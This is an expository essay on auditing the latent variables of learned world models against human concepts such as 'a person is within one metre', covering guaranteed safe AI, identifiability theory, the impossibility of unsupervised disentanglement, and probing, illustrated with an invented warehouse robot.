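# Auditing the latent variables of learned world models against human concepts

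## World models, latent variables and what an audit must establish

In artificial intelligence, a world model predicts how an environment changes, usually given an agent's actions. The idea predates the current wave of deep learning. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), cites an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who added a module to a control system and trained it to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that neural networks could learn a compressed version of an environment without labels, and that an agent could train entirely inside it. Researchers have since built world models for robots, cars, video games and medical imaging, often so that a system can try out an action in the model before taking it in the world.

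Some AI safety researchers want to use world models to prove things as well as to plan, for instance to prove that a robot will not run anyone over or that a kitchen machine will not let a pan overheat. Such a proof needs "person" and "overheat" to refer to something in the model, but a learned world model typically contains no such terms, only numbers that training arranged in whatever way lowered the prediction error. Auditing the latent variables means trying to find out whether any of those numbers, or any combination of them, can represent concepts like "person" and "overheat".

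### From images to latent states

At the core of a learned world model are two functions. The encoder, h, turns an observation x (often a camera image) into a latent state z, the vector that summarises the observation. The latent dynamics, f, take a latent state and an action a and predict the next latent state z′:

z = h(x)

z′ = f(z, a)

The components of z are the latent variables. A rollout is a chain of predictions made by feeding each predicted state back into f with another action. It can run many steps ahead without any new image. Some models also have a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image, but a planner doesn't need one.

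*LeWorldModel*, or LeWM (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), is a small world model that trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It compresses each camera frame into a latent state of 192 numbers. To make a simulated robot arm reach a goal, a planner encodes a picture of the goal, uses the model to predict the results of many candidate action sequences, and refines the sequences whose last predicted state is closest to the latent state of the goal picture. This works without anyone knowing what any of the 192 numbers stands for, which is convenient for control but a problem for anyone who wants to write a safety rule.

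Nor do the numbers have fixed meanings that somebody merely has to look up. Rotate every latent vector in LeWM by the same amount, adjust the predictor to suit, and the training loss stays where it was, because it depends only on distances between vectors and on how closely their overall spread resembles a round Gaussian cloud. A variable that tracked the position of an object before the rotation may track a mixture of position and angle afterwards. (An impossibility theorem makes the general point that, without extra assumptions, data do not determine the latent variables.)

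There is also some doubt about what counts as the latent state. A single image usually omits something relevant, such as a person who has stepped behind a shelf. For this partially observed case, Zidan and colleagues define the latent state as something the model infers from the whole history of observations and actions. Models do this to different degrees. LeWM encodes one frame at a time and passes a short sequence of these encodings to its predictor, while others keep a memory that they update at each step. An auditor therefore has to decide early which numbers to examine, since a concept may be missing from the encoding of the current frame but present in the memory.

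### What the training objective keeps

The main families of world model differ in what training penalises, which largely determines whether z contains any information about a person in the picture.

Dreamer is the best-known model based on reconstruction. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) train a decoder to rebuild each input from the latent state, in order to keep the representations informative. The state combines a recurrent memory with discrete variables that the encoder samples at each step. A competing loss term pushes those variables to be predictable, and therefore simpler. Earlier world models needed that term to be strong for 3D scenes full of needless detail and weak for games where a single pixel may matter. Hafner and colleagues found a setting that works across all their domains, but the two terms still compete. *Diffusion-Steering-Based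 MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes the main shortcoming of reconstruction as the capacity it uses on noise and task-irrelevant information. An auditor may still prefer reconstruction because it penalises an encoder that drops a person from the scene, though the penalty is small if the person is far away and covers few pixels.

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) trains a world model without a decoder. Its training loss adds up the errors in the predicted next latent state, the predicted reward, and the predicted value, meaning the total reward still to come. Hansen, Su and Wang want the model to predict returns accurately, whether or not it can reconstruct the scene. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) gives the rationale that many elements of an observation are irrelevant to control. If the training reward never depended on people, the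 reward and value terms do not train the encoder to represent them, and ignoring them makes the next latent state easier to predict.

Joint-embedding models use neither a decoder nor a reward. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes them as learning through "predictive alignment in representation space": the predictor has to match the encoding of a hidden or future part of the scene, not its pixels. This objective alone has a useless solution, called collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector and every prediction is perfect. LeWM avoids collapse by adding a term that spreads the latent vectors into a Gaussian distribution. The larger V-JEPA 2 avoids it by predicting the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained that encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it,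 and then trained a predictor that takes actions into account on less than 62 hours of robot video. They see an advantage in leaving out unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. But people in a warehouse are also much less predictable than the shelves, so the method might leave out information about them too. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that what their robot model can do depends on what the frozen representation captured. In *LeWAM*, another model in this family, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) train one latent state both to predict the next state and to generate actions.

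The remaining family consists of simulators that produce frames one after another. IRIS, introduced in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022), converts each frame of an Atari game into a handful of discrete symbols, or tokens, from a learned vocabulary. It then trains a Transformer (the architecture behind language models) to predict the next symbols, the reward and the end of the game. DIAMOND, introduced in *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024), generates the next image directly by removing noise step by step, given recent frames and actions. The paper raises the worry that compact discrete codes may lose a traffic light or a pedestrian in the distance. Looking at DIAMOND's frames helps an auditor, but the model has no compact z to examine, only images and the internal activations of a large network.

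### Guaranteed safe AI

The demand for concepts inside a world model comes mainly from a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use the name for approaches with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world, and the specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This certificate can be a full proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure or, in weaker versions, an estimate of that bound that converges as computation increases.

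Take an invented robot that carries boxes through a warehouse. It has one camera and a learned world model, and the safety team has given it one rule: never move fast when a person is within one metre. Before each move, a verifier rolls out the planned actions in the world model and lets the move go ahead only if every step of the rollout satisfies

if p(z) is true, then speed(a) is at most the slow limit,

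where p stands for "a person is within one metre". Speed is easy, since it follows from the commands to the wheels. "Never" is manageable too, because the verifier checks every step. That leaves p.

The verifier has access only to the model, not to the warehouse, so every term in the rule must be a function of the model's state. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues describe the specification as expressed in terms of the world model. Without a world model, one can still verify statements about inputs and outputs, such as "for images in this set, the wheel command stays below that value". But the safety team's rule is about people, and pixels are only evidence about them. If no function of z corresponds to a person being near, the team cannot write the rule in a form the verifier can use. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to describe the world in enough detail to express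 the specification. They also note that a more abstract state can make a specification easier to write and verify but make the predictions less accurate.

This requirement is easy to overlook. In their own sketch for household robots, the specification includes moving safely around people, but the world model entry lists home layouts, household tasks and constraints on the robot, not people. A verifier that used the household entry as written would have nothing to apply the word "people" to. The entry is only a sketch, though, and their entry for self-driving cars does include models of humans.

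A certificate relative to a model is also only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, we can have confidence (1 − ε)ⁿ that a plan proven safe over n steps is safe in the real world. Suppose the warehouse robot's model makes ten predictions a second and errs at most once in a million. An eight-hour shift is 288,000 steps, so our confidence for the whole shift is about 75 per cent. Few safety teams would accept that, and no one has shown that a learned latent model is nearly that accurate.

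### Six levels of world model

World models differ in how much trust they can bear. Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the options by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: machine learning yields a generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models from, say, the scientific literature.
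- Level 3: the world model is one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly drafted with machine learning, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: the world model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics, so that it allows for everything the real system could do.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

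As delivered, all the models described above, from Dreamer to DIAMOND, belong at Level 1. Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the operating conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues put that approach at the top of the scale but doubt it will extend to systems that deal directly with human users, economies or ecosystems. For those systems, they discuss options including having language models write the world model as readable code for people to check. They also allow one system to mix levels, so the warehouse robot could have a rigorous model of its brakes and a much looser one of the staff.

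Auditing latent variables instead starts from a Level 1 model, which already exists and predicts fairly well, and tries to establish enough about its internals for a few terms in a specification to refer to something. It does not make the dynamics readable, so it falls short of Level 3's requirements, and whether it can still support a safety argument is an open question. Zou (2026) gives a reason for caution in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, arguing that designers build current world models to predict and plan, and typically not to represent safety-relevant meanings explicitly. Operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and safety constraints often stay outside the model. If Zou is right, an auditor who finds a clean "person nearby" signal in the latent state has found a by-product of training for something else, and the next round of training could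 remove it.

### The audit as an argument

Suppose the warehouse engineers go ahead. They collect images, label each one according to whether a person is within one metre, and train a readout r that takes the latent state and answers yes or no. They then put r(z) into the rule in place of p(z). For the substitution to be sound, five claims have to be true:

1. Presence: the latent state contains the information whether a person is within one metre.
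2. Recovery: the readout gets that information out.
3. Match: what the readout gets out is the concept the safety team meant, and not some close relative of it.
4. Use: the latent dynamics carry the concept forward correctly, so that the readout is also right about predicted states.
5. Coverage: all of this holds in the dangerous states as well as the ordinary ones.

The safety argument depends on all five claims. An auditor who is 95 per cent sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be about 77 per cent sure that all five are true. The claims also require different evidence, because any one of them can be false while the others appear to be true.

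Presence is the hardest to separate from the rest, since no readout can recover information that z does not contain. If the encoder maps a scene with a person and a scene without one to the same z, nothing computed from z can tell them apart. But presence can also fail for only part of a concept. Suppose the encoder takes one frame at a time, and a worker steps behind a pallet 80 centimetres from the robot. The readout may be correct, mean the right thing and roll forward properly for every visible person, in rare scenes as well as common ones, while z holds no information about the hidden worker. Alonso and colleagues report a related failure in a version of DIAMOND that simulates the shooting game *Counter-Strike*. When the player walks up to a wall or loses sight of the scene, the model may not retain the player's location and may generate a new weapon or a new part of the map. The robot's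 encoder needs memory. More footage of hidden workers, the remedy for a coverage problem, would not help because the encoder's input never includes the earlier frames.

In a failure of recovery, the latent state contains the information but the readout does not extract it. Maes and colleagues tested LeWM on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block around a flat surface. They trained probes (small models that read a quantity out of a frozen latent state) to report the block's angle. A linear probe reached a correlation of 0.90 with the true angle, and a small neural network reached 0.99. For PLDM, an older joint-embedding model, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.97. Each model's latent states were the same for both probes, so the difference came from the readout. In the warehouse, a linear readout might misjudge distances by half a metre even though the latent state determines them to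 the centimetre. The robot could then be safe in practice, because its planner uses information the readout misses, but the engineers would have no way to prove it.

Match can fail even when every score is perfect. Suppose the camera sits 40 centimetres behind the front bumper, and the engineers label their images by distance from the camera. The readout learns that distance exactly, the dynamics preserve it, and the readout reports it accurately throughout the building. But a worker 80 centimetres from the bumper is 1.2 metres from the camera, so the readout outputs "no" and the robot keeps its speed. No test against the engineers' labels can expose the error, because the labels contain it. A more familiar example is a readout that has learned to detect high-visibility vests in a building where all the staff wear them. A visitor in a dark coat would expose that error, so it is partly a failure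 of coverage too. The bumper error occurs even in ordinary conditions, because the engineers measured distance from the camera when they meant distance from the bumper.

An audit must also establish that the readout works on predicted states, because if the robot needs half a second to slow down, a correct reading of the present state comes too late. The predicted reading r(f(h(x), a)) must match the facts after the robot takes action a, and an accurate r(h(x)) does not ensure this. Alonso and colleagues show frames that IRIS generated for the game *Asterix* in which an enemy turns into a reward, back into an enemy, and into a reward again within four frames. Only a few pixels change, but an agent should chase rewards and flee enemies. In a warehouse, a worker might similarly become a stack of boxes at the third step of a rollout. From then on, the readout correctly reports that the predicted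 state contains no person, so the verifier approves the plan. Such errors also tend to grow with the length of the rollout, which is why Maes and colleagues carry out only the first few planned actions before encoding a new image and planning again.

Average scores are almost useless as evidence of coverage. Suppose one image in a thousand shows a person within a metre of the robot, and in one in a thousand of those the person is kneeling to pick something up. A readout that mistakes every kneeling person for a box loses a ten-thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy. Engineers would never notice the error in a test on ordinary days, where presence, recovery, match and use could all pass. The learned dynamics are also less reliable in situations that are rare in the training data. DIAMOND's *Counter-Strike* model, trained on 87 hours of recorded play, drifts more readily in parts of the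 map that players seldom visit. It also lets the player jump again in mid-air, because players in the recordings rarely tried to, so the model never learned that the second jump does nothing. A warehouse log in which robots always kept well clear of people likewise lacks examples from within one metre of a person, where the rule applies.

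## Identifiability: when training data determine the latent variables

An auditor would have far less to test if theory guaranteed in advance how a model's latent variables relate to distance, lighting and whatever else produced the images. Identifiability is a guarantee of that kind. Suppose each image x comes from n ground-truth factors s = (s₁, …, sₙ) through an unknown process g, so that x = g(s), and training produces an encoder h. The latent state is then

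z = h(g(s)).

The latent variables are identifiable if, under stated assumptions about s and g, every encoder that minimises the training loss gives the same z up to a stated class of transformations. Some freedom always remains, because images don't determine whether distance is encoded in metres or feet, or as the third latent variable or the ninetieth. An auditor needs to know how much freedom there is beyond that.

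### What an auditor can do with each guarantee

The most convenient guarantee leaves open only the order of the variables and the scale of each one. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, call this elementwise disentanglement:

z_π(i) = φᵢ(sᵢ) for every i,

where π reorders the variables and each φᵢ is a smooth invertible function of a single number. Such a function either always rises or always falls. One latent variable therefore tracks the distance to the nearest person, and "within one metre" is everything on one side of a single cut-off. The auditor has to find the variable and the cut-off, and a modest number of labelled images near one metre would do for that.

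An affine guarantee allows more mixing but only of a simple kind:

z = Ws + c,

where W is an invertible matrix. Every latent variable may combine every factor, but only as a weighted sum, and another weighted sum undoes the mixing. If the 192 numbers in LeWM were an affine function of 192 factors, 193 labelled images without noise would normally fix the readout for distance. The readout would also stay correct outside the range of the labels. Engineers could fit it to people standing two to ten metres away and trust it at half a metre. Elementwise recovery doesn't allow this, because φ may bend anywhere below two metres. It does preserve order, so the engineers could at least adopt a cautious rule and slow the robot whenever the variable passes its reading at two metres.

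Block-wise identifiability guarantees only that a group of latent variables is an invertible function of a group of factors, z_B = φ(s_B). If the factors are "everything about people", the auditor knows which latent variables encode them and that those variables do not depend on the lighting. Within the group, distance, posture and walking speed may be mixed in any smooth way, so the auditor still needs labels and probably a nonlinear readout. The weakest guarantee, that z is some invertible function of s, establishes only presence, since no information is lost.

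### The impossibility theorem

Without further assumptions, unlabelled images cannot give an auditor more than that weakest guarantee. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) proves this with a theorem first published in 2019. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps T leave the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one.

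Suppose a method finds a perfectly disentangled representation of s, with one latent variable per factor. Imagine a second world whose factors are t = T(s) and whose images come from g(T⁻¹(t)). It produces the same images with the same probabilities, so the method returns the same latent variables. Because these variables match the factors of s one by one, they are thoroughly mixed with respect to t. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinitely many images.

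The simplest case needs only two factors. Let d be the distance to the nearest person and b the brightness of the aisle, independent of each other and rescaled so that both are standard normal. Say the average distance is four metres and the standard deviation one metre, so that d = −3 means one metre. (A normal distribution also allows a few negative distances, which do no harm here.) Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

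u = (d − b)/√2

v = (d + b)/√2

Both new variables have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So u and v have the same joint distribution as d and b. A renderer that starts from u and v can compute d = (u + v)/√2 and b = (v − u)/√2 and then draw the same picture, so no collection of images is evidence for distance and brightness over u and v.

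Suppose training happens to settle on u and v, and an auditor looking for distance picks v, whose correlation with distance is 0.71. A person then stands one metre away in a brightly lit aisle, with d = −3 and b = 2, so v = −0.71. On the distance scale, that value corresponds to about 3.3 metres, so the robot keeps its speed.

Normal variables make this easy because a rotation leaves their joint distribution alone. Locatello and colleagues turn every other case into this one:

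1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard normal value that has that percentile.
3. Rotate, using an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries.
4. Convert the results back to percentiles, and the percentiles back to values on the original scales.

The result has the same distribution as the original factors, whatever that distribution is, and every output depends on every input. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, so there are infinitely many maps T. If the factors are not normal, the conversions make T nonlinear, and weighted sums of its outputs can usually no longer recover the factors.

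Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be done in practice, because real scenes have structure and a learning method may have a built-in preference (an inductive bias) that suits that structure. But someone has to supply that preference, and their experiment with more than 14,000 models found no sign that the usual methods supply it reliably.

### The older problem in signal processing

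Researchers in independent component analysis (ICA) met the same obstacle much earlier. ICA is used to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from several microphone recordings. When each mixture is a weighted sum and the sources are not Gaussian, independence is enough to determine the sources. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that independence is not enough if the mixing can be any nonlinear function. The later theorem adds a way to construct variables that are completely entangled with the originals.

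Even specialists can overlook the problem. In *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) used a construction from the 1999 paper as a counterexample to a theorem by Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan. Wang and Jordan had claimed elementwise recovery whenever the range of each latent variable does not depend on the values of the others. Ghosh and colleagues start with two factors spread evenly over a square. They rotate the points inside a central disc by an angle that grows from zero at the rim to a maximum at the centre (about 186 degrees in their illustration), and leave all other points in place. The points still cover the square evenly and the map is continuous and invertible, so it meets all of the theorem's conditions, yet each new variable mixes both original factors. Wang and Jordan then revised the theorem.

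### Extra information that restores identifiability

The known ways around the impossibility theorem add information that the scrambled variables would contradict.

An auxiliary variable is something recorded alongside each image, such as the hour or the building. In 2020 Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved that latent variables become identifiable if they are independent given such a record and their distributions shift enough as it changes. Under suitable conditions, each variable can be recovered separately. For example, suppose there are two factors and brightness varies twice as much at night as by day. A 45-degree rotation still leaves the daytime distribution unchanged, but it makes u and v correlated at night, which rules it out. A warehouse has many such records, but nobody knows whether its factors are independent given any of them.

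Changes over time can also help identify the latent variables. Suppose distance changes slowly from frame to frame while brightness flickers. Then the present value of u helps to predict the next value of v, whereas distance and brightness each depend only on their own past. If the two factors change at the same rate, this difference disappears.

Paired views are two images of the same scene that share some factors and differ in others. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues showed in 2021 that such pairs can identify the shared factors as a block. Pictures of an aisle with the lamps on and off would separate lighting from everything else, but would leave distance and posture mixed together. *SplitJEPA* (2026) applies this idea to joint-embedding models and tries to recover both the shared block and the varying one. Its success depends on how much varies within the pairs, because a person who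 stands still in every pair would be grouped with the building in the shared block.

Sparse change requires pairs in which only a few factors differ. If a person takes one step closer while the lamps stay as they are, the distance d is the only factor that changes, but the mixed variables u and v both change. Preferring the variables that change least often therefore selects d over u and v. This preference cannot separate factors that always change together.

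A few labels can also determine the latent variables, but many methods train these variables to be independent of one another. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves that such methods fail to separate factors that influence each other, even with labels. In a warehouse with motion-activated lamps, for example, a person's arrival raises the brightness, so a model with independent latent variables cannot represent both the person's presence and the brightness correctly. The paper's own method learns the causal relations together with the latent variables and remained competitive with as few as about 100 labelled images. But it needs part of the causal structure in advance, at a minimum the order in which factors can influence one another.

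### What video provides

Video gives every world model trained on it information about time, but how much that helps to identify the latent variables depends on the world. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, the training recipe LeWM builds on. LeJEPA pulls together the encodings of related images, such as two nearby frames, and avoids collapse with the same Gaussian term as LeWM. The paper proves that if the true factors are independent standard normals, each with the same correlation ρ between consecutive frames, then every encoder that minimises the loss recovers them up to a rotation or reflection.

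The proof divides each latent variable into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of its variance. Between frames the linear part keeps a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part only ρ², and the cubic part ρ³. The total correlation is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ,

with equality only if w₁ = 1. Any curvature makes the encodings of nearby frames less alike, and the loss penalises that.

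Temporal structure thus rules out the curved scramblings but not the rotations, including the 45-degree one. *DSReg* (2026) starts from the resulting problem that each latent variable in a LeJEPA model can still blend several factors, which makes it harder to inspect or change just one factor. This should matter less to an auditor with labels, because a rotation is affine and a linear readout can undo it.

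The Gaussian assumption is a more serious problem. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent factors and steady, additive random change, only the Gaussian distribution gives this guarantee. They tested the theory on images of a simulated arm with two joints. On image pairs sampled to fit the assumptions, a linear readout explained 95 per cent of the variance in the joint angles. They then used recordings of a trained controller reaching for targets. With adjacent frames, the readout explained 71 per cent of the variance for one joint and none for the other. With frames eight steps apart, it explained about 80 per cent for both. The recordings break several assumptions, so the experiment doesn't show which one caused the weaker results. But a warehouse robot's logs also come from a machine pursuing goals, so they probably resemble these recordings more than the sampled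 pairs.

The theorem also requires as many latent variables as factors, but far more than 192 things can vary in a warehouse. In simulations by Klindt and colleagues, encoders with too few variables recovered some directions of variation well and lost the rest. Nobody yet knows what determines which directions an encoder recovers, so information about the person could be lost. Having too many variables is a milder problem. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out that the Gaussian condition then does not determine which part of the latent space carries the factors.

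Other work on video drops the Gaussian assumption and settles for identifying blocks of variables rather than individual ones. *Hierarchical Action Learning for Weakly-Supervised Action Segmentation* (2026) uses five consecutive frames to identify a model's visual and action variables block-wise. Its main assumption is, roughly, that any difference in the hidden variables leaves a statistical trace in neighbouring frames. This fails for a worker who stays hidden behind a pallet for the whole clip. In *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026), the latent state as a whole is identifiable only up to an invertible map, but one part is identifiable up to an affine map because training aligns it with physical factors. Video alone doesn't provide that alignment.

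### What actions provide

All of these results concern the latent state, while a verifier that checks rollouts also depends on the dynamics. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) distinguishes the identifiability of the state, of the dynamics function, and of whatever makes the dynamics differ between environments, and notes that earlier work has concentrated on the state. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, address state and dynamics together for models that receive actions. They assume Gaussian factors that change according to

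s′ = As + Ba + noise,

where a policy (the rule that chose the actions in the training data) picks a. Given two conditions, every optimal model recovers both the factors and the effects of actions, up to one common rotation.

One condition is that the previous state and action must predict some share of the variance in each direction of the state, and the smallest share must exceed the square of the largest. Shelves hardly move, so their share might be 0.99, whose square is about 0.98. Everything else, including a person who may turn round at any moment, would then have to be more than 98 per cent predictable from one step to the next. Otherwise some nonlinear function of the shelf positions may be easier to predict than the person, and the theorem no longer rules out an encoder that represents that function instead. This may be too pessimistic, because the condition is sufficient but not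 necessary, and in simulations by Zhang and colleagues the error changed smoothly as they crossed the boundary.

The other condition is that the training actions vary in every direction even when the state is the same. If the policy always chose a = Ks, every transition would follow s′ = (A + BK)s plus noise, and no amount of data could separate A from B. For example, if a warehouse robot always brakes near people, a model trained on its logs could attribute the slowing entirely to the people, not the brakes. It would then predict that the robot slows down if it accelerates towards a worker, and the verifier would approve that action.

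Adding a little random variation to the actions only just satisfies the condition. Zhang and colleagues show that if the variation has standard deviation σ, some models with an excess error of δ on the training policy have an error of δ/σ² when the actions vary freely, which is a hundred times as large for σ = 0.1. A particular model may do better, but a low error on the logs doesn't guarantee it. In their planning experiments, models trained on more varied actions chose plans that came much closer to the goals.

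Many large video collections contain no record of actions. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves that observations of a single demonstrator do not generally determine what the actions were or what effects they had. Observations of several demonstrators can determine both if the data identify each demonstrator and the demonstrators choose differently in the same situations. A small number of labelled actions is then enough to match the inferred actions to the real ones.

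### Causal representation learning

Causal representation learning allows factors to depend on each other, as brightness depends on people with the motion-activated lamps. It relies on interventions, which change how some of the factors get their values. If the engineers sometimes switch the lamps on at random, brightness no longer depends on people in that footage, and comparing it with ordinary footage helps to separate the two factors.

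Recovering every factor individually requires many such contrasts. According to Acartürk and colleagues, the existing results for general nonlinear images assume that each intervention changes exactly one factor and cuts it off from its usual causes. The results also assume that interventions come in pairs on the same factor, that the two differ sufficiently, that the images in each setting are independent draws, and that the number of factors is known. The results don't require knowing which factor an intervention changed, but it is hard to think of a working robot whose data meet all the other conditions.

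Acartürk and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result for interventions that may change several factors at once and need not cut them off from their causes. If the changed factors include all of their own causes, and the interventions together shift the distribution in enough different directions, the changed factors are identifiable as a block.

They tested the approach on images of a simulated robot arm with six joints. In a version that met all the older, stricter assumptions, their method, trained without joint-angle labels, performed almost as well as a supervised system trained with labels for 5 per cent of the data, about 6,500 poses. It was slightly better on two joints and worse on four. Its typical error on the worst joint was about 27 degrees, compared with 5 for the supervised system trained with every label. They also used 1,000 further samples with known angles to set the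 scale of each latent variable, so the evaluation still needed some labels.

Continuous video was harder, since it violated the assumptions of the block theorem as well. Here Acartürk and colleagues reserved six of 32 latent variables for the joints. A nonlinear readout from those six explained 61 per cent of the variance in the joint angles, compared with 23 per cent when the model was trained only on reconstruction. But a readout from all 32 variables explained 67 per cent, down from 77 per cent with reconstruction alone. Training only on reconstruction might therefore be better for an auditor, because a probe can search all 32 variables but cannot recover information the encoder dropped.

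Intervening on a robot arm is also much easier than intervening on people. A robot can move its joints in any pattern and change its distance from a worker by driving around, but it cannot control whether the worker kneels or steps out from behind a shelf. If the staff also decide where the boxes go, even the boxes fail the condition, because the robot cannot change one of the causes of their positions. The engineers could stage scenes with volunteers or mannequins, but the block would then cover only the kinds of change they thought to stage.

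### Why labels help, and where they stop helping

The main reply to the impossibility theorem is that it is about learning without labels, and the warehouse engineers have labels. I think this reply is good but limited.

The rule about slowing down needs only a correct readout, even if no latent variable stands for distance. Such a readout exists whenever z is an invertible function of the factors. In the 45-degree example, it is (u + v)/√2 < −3. Locatello and colleagues contrast their result with supervised learning, where even a nearest-neighbour classifier converges on the right answer as labelled data accumulate.

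Identifiability still affects how simple the readout can be. Klindt and colleagues note that a linear probe can recover the factors exactly only if the latent state is linearly identifiable. A more flexible probe can handle a nonlinear transformation of the factors, but it needs more labels, including some from every region where the transformation curves.

Labels settle the readout only where there are labelled data. The twisted disc of Ghosh and colleagues shows how badly the readout can fail elsewhere. If the disc is small and covers the dangerous states, a probe trained on labelled images from outside it gets a perfect score, because the twisted latent variables equal the true factors there. Inside the disc, the probe reads points rotated by up to half a circle. Unlabelled images cannot expose the error, since the twisted variables have the same distribution as the true ones. On the original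 square, a disc of radius 0.1 holds less than 1 per cent of the data.

Real encoders probably don't contain twists this sharp. But an engineer who assumes so is relying on an inductive bias, and a good test score on ordinary images is no evidence for it. An affine guarantee would be most valuable here, because labels from safe distances would then determine the readout at dangerous distances.

### Infinite data and untestable premises

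It is doubtful whether anyone can obtain such a guarantee for a real model. The theorems of Klindt and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues describe the best possible encoder given unlimited data, and neither paper works out how the error shrinks as the data grow. Klindt and colleagues do bound the error of an encoder that falls short of the optimum. If its loss is too high by δ and the encodings have exactly the right spread, the expected squared error is at most D + D², where

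D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, which is small compared with each factor's variance of 1. For ρ = 0.99, a more realistic value for adjacent video frames, it is about 0.76. Recovery in their simulations was best at high ρ, so the bound is too pessimistic there. An auditor also could not compute the bound for a warehouse, because ρ is a property of the hidden factors.

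More data would not settle the premises either, because, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, observations alone cannot reveal whether the hidden factors are Gaussian. They argue that quantities relevant to a task are often sums of many small influences and so tend towards a Gaussian distribution, but they describe this as an argument rather than evidence. The argument seems weak for concepts in a safety rule such as "a person is present", which is either true or false and so cannot be Gaussian. They also checked their proofs, except for some standard background results, with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. This leaves little doubt that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it does not show whether the premises hold in a warehouse.

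Most of the theorems also assume that the image determines the factors. This assumption fails when the camera cannot see something, such as a worker behind a pallet or a hidden joint. Acartürk and colleagues found that when the camera angle consistently hid one joint of the arm, their method could not recover that joint without another camera. Ghosh and colleagues have a similar worry about the assumption that Wang and Jordan added to repair their theorem. That assumption restricts how two alternative representations may relate to each other, and it is unclear what it implies about the process that generates the data or how to test it.

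Some premises are easier to check. The engineers have a record of every action their robot took, so they can estimate how much its actions varied in similar situations and add random variation where there was too little. They cannot safely add variation near people, so data on what happens when the robot speeds up beside a worker would have to come from a simulator or tests with a mannequin.

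## Probes and dictionaries: reading a concept out of a latent state

When no theorem establishes what the latent variables stand for, an auditor has to find out by experiment, usually by training a probe, such as the warehouse engineers' readout r, on labelled examples. Probes take few resources to train and work on any model whose internal numbers can be recorded, but interpreting a high score is much harder than getting one.

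### Fitting a probe

For the concept "a person is within one metre", the procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the world model, so that training the probe cannot change the latent states.
2. Choose which numbers to read. A large encoder computes its output in a series of layers, and a concept may be easy to read in a middle layer and hard to read in the last one.
3. Record latent states and label each one, using a simulator, a laser scanner or people who look at the images.
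4. Split the recordings into training, validation and test sets by episode (one continuous run of the robot), not by frame.
5. Fit the probe to the training set.
6. Choose settings on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end.

A linear probe for a true-or-false concept computes

P(yes) = σ(w·z + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the correct labels become probable. For the 192 numbers in LeWM, this means 193 parameters. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has 194,001.

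Splitting by episode matters because consecutive camera frames are nearly identical. At ten frames a second, a worker who stands beside the robot for a minute appears in 600 frames. If the engineers shuffle the frames before splitting them, the same worker in the same spot appears in both the training and test sets, and a probe that has memorised his red cap gets a perfect score. Holding out all frames of some workers or buildings is an even stricter test.

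### What success and failure show

A good test score shows that the latent state contains the labelled information and that the probe extracts it, at least for states like those in the test set. This supports the presence and recovery claims but does not settle the match or use claims.

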